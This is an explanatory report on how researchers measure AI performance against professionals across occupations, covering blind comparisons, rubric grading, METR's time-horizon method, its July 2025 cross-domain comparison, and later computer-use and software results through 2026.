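# How close AI is to expert performance across occupations and domains

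## What these tests measure, and the terms they use

AI systems can match an experienced professional in one kind of work and fall far short in another. The same system might draft a sound contract clause but botch a floor plan. The size of the gap between AI and professionals, and whether it is shrinking equally fast in every field, matters to anyone who wants to know which jobs AI will change first. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to measure this gap across many occupations at once.

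Most paid work has no answer key. Older AI tests resembled school exams, with one right answer per question, so a computer could mark them in seconds. A slide deck or a marketing plan can be good or bad in many ways, and two competent people may disagree about which. Every group that builds a test has therefore had to define success for itself. Four definitions are in common use: whether an expert prefers the AI's work to a professional's, whether a client or manager would accept it, how much of a checklist it meets, and how long a task the AI can complete, measured in human working time.

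### Four yardsticks

In a blind comparison, an expert receives two unlabelled pieces of work for the same task, one from an AI system and one from a professional, and picks the better one or calls a tie. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, uses this method. The main result is usually the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which experts rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

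Expert parity is the point at which judges rate AI work as good as an experienced professional's, and where that point falls depends on how ties are counted. Suppose the AI wins 30 comparisons out of 100, ties 20 and loses 50. Its win-or-tie rate is 50%, but its score is only 40% if each tie counts as half a win. Two equally good professionals who tied 20 times in 100 would each win 40 of the other 80 comparisons, so each would have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Setting parity at a 50% win-or-tie rate is therefore somewhat generous to the AI, and any claim of parity needs to include how ties were counted.

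Under an acceptance yardstick, the judge decides whether the person who ordered the work would accept it. For example, a client who paid for a product animation either accepts the file or sends it back. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had evaluators decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work on freelance projects, with the paid professional's version available for comparison. The automation rate is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's, so this test mixes acceptance with comparison.

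Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, use a lower standard. Experienced workers rated each AI answer from 1 to 9 on how a hypothetical manager would see it, and the main measure counts a rating of 7 or higher as a success. A 7 means the work is minimally sufficient and needs no edits. Average-worker quality is an 8, so an answer can count as a success and still be worse than an average worker's.

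Checklists, which researchers usually call rubrics, break a task into statements that a judge can mark true or false. For a company valuation, one item might be that the answer gives the correct price-to-earnings ratio. In *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), professionals wrote such items for tasks in banking, consulting and law. Scores report either the average share of items met or the share of tasks in which the work meets every item. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, calls the second, stricter form "all-or-nothing" grading. The two scores are easy to confuse but can differ widely. If a system meets each item 80% of the time, independently of the others, its average share is 80%, but it meets every item in a five-item task only 33% of the time and in a ten-item task 11% of the time.

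The time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, have the system try the same tasks, and find the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A system that fixes half of the software bugs that take an engineer an hour has a horizon of about one hour. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

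The hours in a time horizon are the time a person would need for the task. The AI may need only minutes, and a longer horizon does not mean that it can work alone for longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours; somebody who already knows the project would be quicker. METR bases its task times mostly on the people who completed the tasks and leaves out failed attempts, so the horizon does not compare the AI's success rate with a person's, and a 50% success rate does not mean the AI is on par with people.

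### How one system gets very different scores

The same piece of work can score differently depending on how it is graded. Suppose an AI system writes a market report that would take an analyst ten hours. The report meets nine of the ten items on the checklist, but it gets one revenue figure wrong and the labels on its main chart overlap. It scores 90% if graded by the share of items met, but zero under all-or-nothing grading. A client would probably send it back, and a manager would probably call it useful with edits, which is below the passing mark. In a blind comparison, the result depends on the analyst's report. If the analyst rushed and made two errors, the AI may win. In a time-horizon estimate, the attempt would most likely count as a failure on a ten-hour task.

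Automatic marking can also miss qualities that matter in practice. Software tests check whether a program gives the right outputs, but the people who maintain a project also want documentation, readable code and tests for anything new. METR's *Research Update* (2025) lists five ways AI-written code can fall short of being usable in a project, and METR expects ordinary tests to catch only one of them, missing or incorrect core functionality. Checklists have a similar weakness where quality is hard to put into words. Mazeika and colleagues tried checklists in preliminary work but switched to an overall judgement, because a design could satisfy the checklist and still fail professional standards.

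Scores also depend on how many attempts a system gets and how many must succeed. Vidgen and colleagues ran each system eight times on every task and reported the chance of passing on one attempt, of passing at least once in eight, and of passing all eight times. A system with a 25% chance of passing on every attempt at every task would pass a task at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time and almost never pass it all eight times. A system that always passes a quarter of the tasks and never passes the rest would score 25% on all three measures. Both systems have the same single-attempt score, even though the difference between them would matter to an employer.

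Finally, tests differ in how much information they give the system. Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context of a task into the request, whereas Vidgen and colleagues placed the system in a simulated office, where it had to search the files for what it needed. A self-contained request leaves out the work of finding out what the task is, which takes up a good part of people's time at work.

### O*NET and scaffolds

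Most researchers who test AI across many kinds of work start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues used it to select occupations, Mertens and colleagues drew their tasks from it, and *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a test built on long professional workflows, uses it to define the industries covered.

O*NET describes job duties, but whoever builds a test must turn each description into an actual assignment, so two tests can both report a figure for lawyers while containing quite different legal work. Mazeika and colleagues found O*NET less suited to freelance projects and instead used the categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, which makes their domains hard to match to those in other tests.

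The tests measure a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop, so that it can open a file, run a program, read the error message and try again. Kwa and colleagues call the model and scaffold together an "agent", and some newer papers, including *ShellBench*, use "harness" instead of "scaffold". METR picks a scaffold for each model using a small practice set before the real test begins. When scores rise over time, part of the rise may therefore come from better scaffolds.

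### The curve that links success to task length

Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, and several studies describe the fall with the same equation, which uses log-odds. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a success rate of 50%, about +1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no ceiling. An increase from 50% to 73% adds about one unit, as does an increase from 95% to 98%.

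The logistic model then reads:

log-odds of success = slope × (log of the horizon − log of the task's duration)

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the success rate is 50%. The success-duration slope is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length, measured by how long people take, doubles. For a system with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds are −2 × 0.6 = −1.2. The odds are then 0.30, and the success rate is 0.30 / 1.30, or about 23%.

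The studies report slopes in different units because they use different logarithms. A tenfold increase in duration contains 3.32 doublings, so multiplying a slope per doubling by 3.32 gives the slope per tenfold increase, and 0.6 becomes about 2.0. Mertens and colleagues report slopes per tenfold increase, with a minus sign because success falls as duration grows. METR's formula uses natural logarithms, in which the same slope is 0.87. Comparing the two printed coefficients directly therefore gives an error of a factor of about 2.3.

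The equation also gives horizons for stricter success rates. The example system's horizon is about 12 minutes at 80% success and 18 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is unreliable. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, says a real 99% estimate would need roughly 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length. The curve also gives very short tasks almost no chance of failure, yet AI systems do occasionally fail them. METR (2026) explains in a post on modelling assumptions that a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one.

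Other curves are possible. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decay. Success then halves with every additional horizon's length of work. The two models agree at one hour and part company for long tasks:

| Task duration | Logistic model, slope 0.6 per doubling | Constant risk of failure |
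|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

The slope also affects how fast progress appears to be. Suppose a new model adds 0.6 to the log-odds on every task. The horizon doubles if the slope is 0.6 per doubling, but grows 64-fold if the slope is 0.1. Mertens and colleagues note this effect and prefer to track changes in success rates, which seems safer where the curve is flat.

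### Level, rate and staggering

"Progress" can mean three different things, so this report uses a separate term for each. The level is how well AI does in a domain at a given date, on a stated measure. The rate is how fast that level rises, also on a stated measure. Staggering is the spacing between the dates when AI reaches expert level in different domains.

Which domain has improved more can depend on the measure. If success rises from 50% to 60% in one domain and from 90% to 95% in another, the first has gained more in percentage points (10 against 5) but less in log-odds (0.41 against 0.75). For time horizons, the rate of improvement is usually expressed as the doubling time, which is how long the horizon of the best available systems takes to double.

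The staggering between fields depends on both AI's current level in each field and its rate of improvement there. If expert level means a 16-hour horizon, and AI has just reached it in software but has a one-hour horizon in accounting, then accounting is four doublings behind. AI would reach expert level in accounting two years later if the horizon there doubles every six months, or four years later if it doubles every year. Real cases are messier because expert level may not mean the same horizon in every field. A radiologist reads a scan in minutes, while an engineer may spend months on a bridge.

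The spacing between the dates when AI reaches expert level in different domains matters to a long-running dispute over whether advanced AI will arrive abruptly or gradually. If AI reached expert level in most kinds of work within a few months, employers and governments would face nearly the whole change at once. If the dates were a decade apart, they would have warning from the early domains, even if each domain changed quickly. Mertens and colleagues draw a related contrast between "crashing waves", in which a steep slope means that AI goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success on a narrow band of tasks in a short time, and "rising tides", in which success rates rise together on tasks of all lengths. Their contrast mainly concerns the slope, which does not by itself determine how abrupt the overall arrival would be, because domains with steep curves could still be widely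 spaced.

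## METR's comparison of nine benchmarks, from mathematics to driving

Kwa and colleagues measured the first time horizons in March 2025, using 170 tasks that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to 30 hours. They found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) kept that figure when it enlarged the task suite. A later revision of the paper gives OpenAI's o3 model a horizon of about 110 minutes. Nearly all the tasks came from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The researchers expected horizons to differ in fields such as research mathematics, computational biology or law, but tested none of them.

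METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, was the first attempt to put many fields on this scale. There was already reason to expect large differences between fields, because computers had overtaken the best people at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019.

### Where the human times came from

The March paper had required more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. For the follow-up, METR avoided that expense by reusing existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A benchmark had to meet two conditions: METR could at least estimate how long its tasks take people, and many leading AI systems had public scores on it. METR counts nine benchmarks, and its appendix describes eleven sources of data, including its own software suite:

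| Source | Work tested | Basis for the human times |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own suite | Software and research tasks | Timed attempts for most of the 170 tasks, estimates for about 24 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs in open-source software | Estimates by annotators for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | One researcher's past practice times: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
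| MATH | Contest mathematics | The same researcher timed himself on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | His estimate of how contestants should divide a 180-minute exam |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | Average of two experts' times for each question |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
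| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance driven, at assumed speeds |
| RLBench | Moving objects with a simulated robot arm | Length of demonstrations for 18 tasks |

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the March paper, is the researcher in three of these rows. For MATH, he built a small app and worked through problems until he had four examples at each of five difficulty levels. He got 24 of the 28 problems right.

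People also fail tasks, so METR divided the human time by the human success rate on OSWorld, MATH and the AIME. If a task takes ten minutes and half of the people who try it succeed, it counts as a 20-minute task, because that is the expected total time if new people keep trying until one succeeds. On OSWorld, where people succeeded 72% of the time, the adjustment increases every task's time by 38%.

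The effect is much larger on the AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions. Kwa assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, so the questions range from roughly 5 to 24 minutes. He estimated that a strong contestant gets the first question right 98% of the time and the last one 10% of the time. After the adjustment, the last question counts as a task of about four hours, and the range of lengths grows from fivefold to nearly fiftyfold. A long horizon in contest mathematics therefore mostly means success on questions that people get wrong, rather than the ability to keep a four-hour project on track.

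METR did not adjust the times in its own suite, because many participants failed for reasons that do not apply to AI, such as giving up early. It notes that this may make the software horizons look short compared with the others.

### From published scores to a horizon

METR kept the logistic curve from the March paper and added a correction for lucky guesses. Such a correction usually takes this form:

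success rate = c + (1 − c) × logistic curve

Here c is the chance of guessing the right answer. METR set it to zero for free-response questions and to 1/n for questions with n options. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so c is 1/1000 there. On four-option questions, a system that knows the answer half the time would score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%, so its horizon would look too long without the correction.

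Each AI system's curve has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope. Where scores were available for individual tasks, or for groups such as easy, medium and hard, METR estimated both by maximum likelihood, choosing the pair of values that made the observed scores most probable. For example, if a system solves 80% of ten-minute tasks and 50% of 40-minute tasks, its horizon is 40 minutes. Its log-odds of success fall by 1.39 over two doublings of task length, so its slope is about 0.7 per doubling.

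Many leaderboards publish only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the average on its own software suite, and searched for the horizon at which the curve's average prediction over all the tasks equals the published score. With this method, small differences between high scores produce large differences in the estimated horizon. On an imaginary benchmark with equal numbers of 4-, 16- and 64-minute tasks, a system that scores 50% overall has a horizon of 16 minutes. At 80% the horizon is about 110 minutes, and at 90% it is about five hours, although no task is longer than 64 minutes.

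The method only makes sense if longer tasks are harder for AI. METR therefore dropped a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the systems had a slope below 0.25, which means that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. It also left out a few results with slopes that low from the benchmarks it kept.

To estimate growth rates, METR drew a trend line through only the systems whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier system. In the detailed charts, it calculated doubling times over the period when this line was within the range of the benchmark's task lengths. The growth rates are therefore better supported than the highest horizons, many of which are longer than the longest task tested.

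METR used a separate method for driving. A volunteer website collects the distances that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software covers between disengagements, when a person takes over. METR converted these distances into times, assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success on a one-hour task. The horizon is the time by which half of all drives have failed. If failures occur at a constant rate, this equals the average time between failures multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, so an average of 60 minutes between disengagements gives a horizon of 42 minutes.

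### What METR found in each domain

Results were fairly similar for science questions, contest mathematics, programming puzzles and software tasks. In these domains, the best systems in mid-2025 had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Growth was among the fastest on Mock AIME, a contest mathematics benchmark, where the horizon doubled about every three months. METR's own software suite was in the middle, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months since 2024, so software was not unusual. A later section discusses whether doubling times of two and six months count as similar.

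Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the leading group, or roughly one to two and a half minutes when the software horizon was 100 minutes. The two benchmarks were OSWorld, where the system sees the screen and moves the mouse, and WebArena, where it can read a web page's underlying structure as text. METR gives the factor as about 50 in one passage and about 100 in another, so the exact figure is uncertain. Computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as those in the leading group, and METR described them as about two years behind.

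Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that people completed about 73% of OSWorld tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. If every task took the median time, METR's method would give such a system a horizon of a little over a minute and a half. The systems were failing at quick tasks that most people can do. The benchmark's creators examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the system had planned the right steps. METR suggests poor tools as one explanation, but says this might not account for the weak results on WebArena.

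This kind of bottleneck makes it hard to predict how the gap will change. Better clicking could raise the horizon quickly if clicking is the main obstacle, but it might not if weak results on WebArena have another cause. The levels in the comparison are also out of date. METR put the best software horizon at about 12 hours in March 2026, and scores in the other domains have risen since the comparison.

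Tesla's software was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. That is one doubling about every 20 months, compared with one every two to six months in the leading group.

METR judged that progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain. Exponential growth means that a horizon doubles at regular intervals, but the length of those intervals can differ a lot between domains. From this, METR concluded that even where AI could then replace people for only seconds or minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. METR still cites the comparison in its guide to time horizons, where it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

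### When longer tasks are not harder

Video-MME, which tests video understanding, did not meet METR's criterion for a usable benchmark. It asks questions about clips that last from under two minutes to an hour. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. Its log-odds of success fell by only about 0.15 for each doubling in length, well below METR's minimum of 0.25. Extending that decline to a 50% success rate gives a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, which would be almost useless as a measure of the model's ability because no video in the benchmark is longer than an hour.

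METR tested whether irrelevant footage in long videos was the explanation and found that it was not. It used CG-Bench, another set of video questions, whose annotations mark the segments a viewer needs in order to answer. METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on all 3,000 questions. Each doubling in the length of the relevant segments lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and the margin of error included zero.

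METR suspects that the difficulty of a question about a video depends on the number of steps needed to answer it. Questions about a one-hour film and a five-minute clip may both require the viewer to find and compare two scenes. People can also skip through a video, so its running time is not a good estimate of how long they need to answer. Measured human times might predict difficulty better, but METR could not find any.

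SWE-Lancer consists of about 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork with the prices that clients paid, which should be a fair guide to the hours of work involved. But a job's price had no significant relationship with the success of OpenAI's o1 model. This is puzzling because the jobs resemble those in other software benchmarks where length does predict difficulty. Kwa wrote in a METR note in January 2026 that he still did not know the reason. METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" from such data and would instead report the share of the money earned, or the average score.

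Even within the leading group, the link was not always stable. On GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark, it appeared strong for the older GPT-4 Turbo and weak for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best systems did nearly as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones, so their horizons on this benchmark mean little. METR's rule removes the worst of these results, but it also limits the study's conclusions about growth to domains in which human time predicts difficulty for AI. The video results show that it does not do so in every domain.

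### Weak points in the human data

An error in the human times distorts the growth rate when it is proportionally larger for short tasks than for long ones, or the reverse. But if Kwa takes twice as long over every mathematics problem as METR's usual participants would, all the horizons in that domain double and the doubling time stays the same.

Kwa and colleagues had already found this problem on SWE-bench Verified. Annotators had estimated that an engineer familiar with the code would fix many of the bugs in under 15 minutes, and the researchers converted this to an average of 3.9 minutes. When METR had its own participants fix four of these bugs, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks rated at one to four hours took two to three hours each, which fits the estimate. Because the easy tasks took much longer than estimated, the weaker systems got horizons that were too short. Anthropic's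 Claude 3 Opus had a horizon nearly eight times longer on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, while the stronger o1's was slightly shorter. Progress on SWE-bench Verified therefore looked faster than it was, with a doubling time of about 70 days, against 143 days for the 2024 systems on METR's own tasks.

Four bugs are a tiny sample, but they show that rough time estimates can change a doubling time by a factor of two. Most of the other benchmarks in the July study had no comparable check. METR later compared its own researchers' estimates with timed attempts at the same software tasks and concluded that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Random errors of that size partly cancel out over many tasks, but they would not if estimators shared a tendency to underestimate the easy tasks.

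Horizons also depend on whose times METR uses. In the March paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of a software project to fix problems in its code, so an AI system's horizon on that work would be longer by the same factor if METR used the contractors' times. A twofold difference between the horizons for science questions and software therefore means very little, although a gap of 40 to 100 times for computer use is harder to attribute to the choice of people.

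Even METR's own suite had few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks in the original suite that were one to four hours long, the range where the best systems of 2025 had their horizons.

### How METR's shortcuts held up

METR tested its method of estimating horizons from overall scores, using benchmarks for which it also had detailed results. On its own software suite, the method gave horizons within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%. This is reassuring, but the test favoured the method because the assumed slope of 0.6 came from that same suite.

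The shortcut matched the more detailed method less well on the AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, where it made the horizon grow faster. METR gives a different reason for each benchmark. The overall scores for the AIME came from a different collection of results, which was missing early 2024 systems. On GPQA, the slope was lower for strong systems than for weak ones. On LiveCodeBench, the true slope was much steeper than 0.6.

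The imaginary benchmark of 4-, 16- and 64-minute tasks shows how a wrong slope has this effect. With the assumed slope of 0.6, an improvement from 80% to 90% raises the horizon from about 110 minutes to about five hours, a factor of 2.8. If the true slope is 1.2, the same improvement raises it from about 63 minutes to 115, a factor of only 1.8. LiveCodeBench's slope seems to be about 1.2 or steeper. METR calculated that LiveCodeBench's hard problems would have to take 40 times as long as its easy ones for the slope to match the one on METR's suite, but Kwa had put the ratio at five.

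All three errors made progress look faster. That matters most for computer use, because METR still wanted task-by-task scores for OSWorld and WebArena, among other benchmarks. The finding that AI was improving as fast at computer use as at software may be right, but it rests on the weaker method and on two benchmarks. METR says its uncertainty about OSWorld is high.

Later work gives the shortcut some support. In March 2026, METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting its software data, and using a single slope for all systems best predicted the results on unseen groups of tasks. It is therefore sensible to assume that systems share a slope within one benchmark. Applying the software slope to desktop work is a stronger assumption, which this comparison did not test.

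Equal multiples may also not mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 of METR's software tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Difficulty rose fairly steadily overall, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

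In the July comparison, computer use was at around two minutes and the leading group at around 100, so the gap between them includes the whole of that flat stretch. If computer tasks behaved like METR's software tasks, a gap of 40 to 100 times would exaggerate how far behind the AI was. Computer tasks may behave differently, since clicking through a desktop is very different from the work in METR's suite. The reanalysis still supports the software trend. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes, the results followed METR's published horizons almost exactly.

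### Which domains could enter the comparison

METR's main reply to doubts about any single benchmark is that many noisy results point the same way. This is a fair argument if the errors are independent, but they are partly shared. One person supplied the human times for three of the benchmarks in the leading group, and all the benchmarks except driving went through the same kind of selection.

Benchmark designers choose tasks that AI cannot yet do but might soon, because a test on which every system would score zero for a decade would be of little use. Kwa says in his January 2026 note that METR itself mostly makes tasks that models may be able to do in one or two years. METR accepts that this selection could bias the study towards domains with fast progress. It also expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones, because tasks that are cheap to run and score are also convenient for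 training AI. It does not know whether the gap between benchmark and real tasks stays constant or widens.

Some evidence suggests that the gap is not widening. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer software tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or unclear feedback. Systems did worse on the messier tasks, but success rates on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the cleaner and the messier half. However, no task scored above 8 out of 16, and the researchers estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, so these results are little evidence about work that messy.

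Driving is the only domain in the study with results from everyday use, and it also showed the slowest progress. Because the driving data come from one product, they cannot show whether progress is generally slower in real-world use than on benchmarks. The slow growth could also be specific to driving or to Tesla, which was probably well behind its rival Waymo. Waymo did not publish the data METR needed. The Tesla results may also be skewed because drivers may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well.

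The claim that no domain was clearly slower than exponential is also weaker than it may sound. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four growth curves fitted METR's software results equally well, including one that levels off. METR had more and better data on software than on anything else, so the shape of the curve certainly can't be determined from a handful of systems on a benchmark with estimated task lengths. METR's comparison found no sign of stagnation, but it could easily have missed a gradual slowdown.

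The study's largest gap is in the domains it covers. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks test almost none of the skills either requires. None involves persuading a client or examining a patient. The study also has very few domains with short horizons, so it cannot show whether fields that start far behind usually catch up. METR considers these short-horizon domains especially important because when AI could automate a whole occupation depends on the last skills it acquires.

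## Software, cyber security, mathematics and computer use since 2025

Computer use is the best test of whether a domain that starts far behind catches up, stays equally far behind or stalls. METR estimated that in March 2025 its time horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter than software's but growing about as fast. If it doubled every four months, it would be 32 times longer by November 2026, after five doublings. A horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes would grow to roughly 30 to 80 minutes.

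OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks behind that estimate, is too easy to test the whole prediction. Epoch AI put the best score in spring 2025 at 42.5%, which corresponds to a horizon of about 1.8 minutes by METR's method if all the tasks took the median time. A horizon 32 times longer would mean a score of about 94%, well above the 72% that people scored. Further improvement could then add only a few points, and a handful of faulty tasks could hide it.

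Epoch AI expected scores above 85% by the end of 2025, higher than METR's trend implied. On the same assumptions, a score of 85% corresponds to a horizon of about 19 minutes, and a horizon that doubles every four months would not reach that length until mid-2026.

### Computer use on tasks of an hour or more

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a much harder version of the test, came out in June 2026. It replaced the short, narrow tasks with complete professional workflows that span several applications and involve specialised desktop software. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on a scaffold for long tasks, the 108 workflows take humans a median of about 1.6 hours. That is about 50 times the median for the original OSWorld.

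The benchmark has two scores, one for tasks completed in full and a partial score that gives credit for verified progress. In *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026), the model of the same name completed 18.5% of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 48.4%. Qwen-CUA-Max, a larger version with over a trillion parameters, completed 21.2% in full and had a partial score of 53.3%.

Only the full-completion score can be used to estimate a time horizon. If every task took 1.6 hours and the slope were METR's usual 0.6 per doubling, a full-completion score of 21.2% would imply a horizon of about 21 minutes. If the tasks were split evenly between 24 minutes, 1.6 hours and 6.4 hours, the horizon would be about 16 minutes. Using the partial score in the same formula would wrongly give nearly two hours.

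Growth from 1.8 minutes in spring 2025 to between 16 and 21 minutes in August 2026 is one doubling about every five months. A four-month doubling time would have given about 30 minutes. Progress in computer use has certainly not stalled, and it seems to have roughly kept pace with the 2025 trend.

This is a rough estimate. The slope comes from software, and a slope half as steep would put the August horizon below five minutes, while one twice as steep would put it at about 45 minutes. There may also be better systems than Qwen-CUA-Max, which would put the frontier further along. The 1.8 minutes include METR's 38% adjustment for people who failed. Applying the same adjustment to OSWorld 2.0 would raise the 21 minutes to 29, almost exactly on the trend, but there is no particular reason to think that people fail both sets of tasks equally often.

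The longer tasks also help clarify whether poor mouse control was all that held computer use back in the 2025 comparison. Qwen-CUA-Max took an average of 207 steps per task. If every step had to be right and errors were independent, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.3% of the time to complete 21% of the tasks. At that rate it would finish a ten-step task 93% of the time. Real agents can notice and undo mistakes, so their individual steps are probably less reliable than this, but an agent that regularly missed the buttons it tried to click would not get far in a 200-step workflow.

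The failures on the new benchmark also look different, more like careless mistakes than difficulty using a mouse. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) summarises an analysis by Yuan and colleagues, who traced the failures to problems such as losing track of constraints or intermediate information, overlooking parts of the computer's state that are not visible on screen, and not checking the result.

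Scores on OSWorld 2.0 are not always comparable. The main official baselines typically use only the mouse and keyboard, whereas the agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* can also type commands directly into the operating system, which is often a quicker way to search files or process a long document. Some tasks require the agent to ask a user for information or permission, and an AI model plays the user. In that paper, the same model acted as the agent and the simulated user, and did part of the grading. A higher score from such a setup could reflect better tools or more lenient grading, so it would be weak evidence that AI had become better at using a desktop.

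### Software horizons reach the end of the task suite

For software, the record is far better, at least up to early 2026. In January 2026 METR released *Time Horizon 1.1*, for which it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Some of them moved a good deal:

| Model | Horizon on the old suite (minutes) | Horizon on the new suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 |
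| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The new values are mostly within the old margins of error, but those for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured since 2024. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it did not select them by a strict rule. The change of tasks shortened the measured doubling time by about 20% without any change in the models. A difference of that size between two domains, each with its own tasks, would therefore not show that AI is improving faster in one of them.

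METR also moved its tests to new software in the same update, which affected the results less. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software, but on the new task suite the old and new software gave nearly the same time horizons.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the fitting procedure that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% reduction equals five to six weeks of progress, so the correction hardly affects the overall trend.

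Saturation is a bigger problem, and it arrived quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that in mid-January, when the longest time horizon on software tasks was about five hours, she predicted that it would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below 15. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

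Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap of over a year of progress at a four-month doubling time. She attributes the uncertainty to the suite having far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and to more of the long tasks having guessed human times. In the January suite, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

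The result of a single task can change such an estimate a lot. Suppose a suite has ten tasks of about 16 hours each and an AI system completes five, so its horizon is 16 hours. If it completed one more, its success rate would rise to 60% and, with a slope of 0.6, its horizon would rise to about 26 hours. Once a system passes nearly all of the longest tasks, the data can't determine the task length at which it would fail half the time.

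On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker. It put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Mythos Preview was still the latest entry in early September. The tracker also had no values for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so a gap in the chart doesn't show that progress stopped.

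Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was still within the range of the tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts it at four hours. With a slope of 0.6, this would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 20 hours, in line with METR's lower bound.

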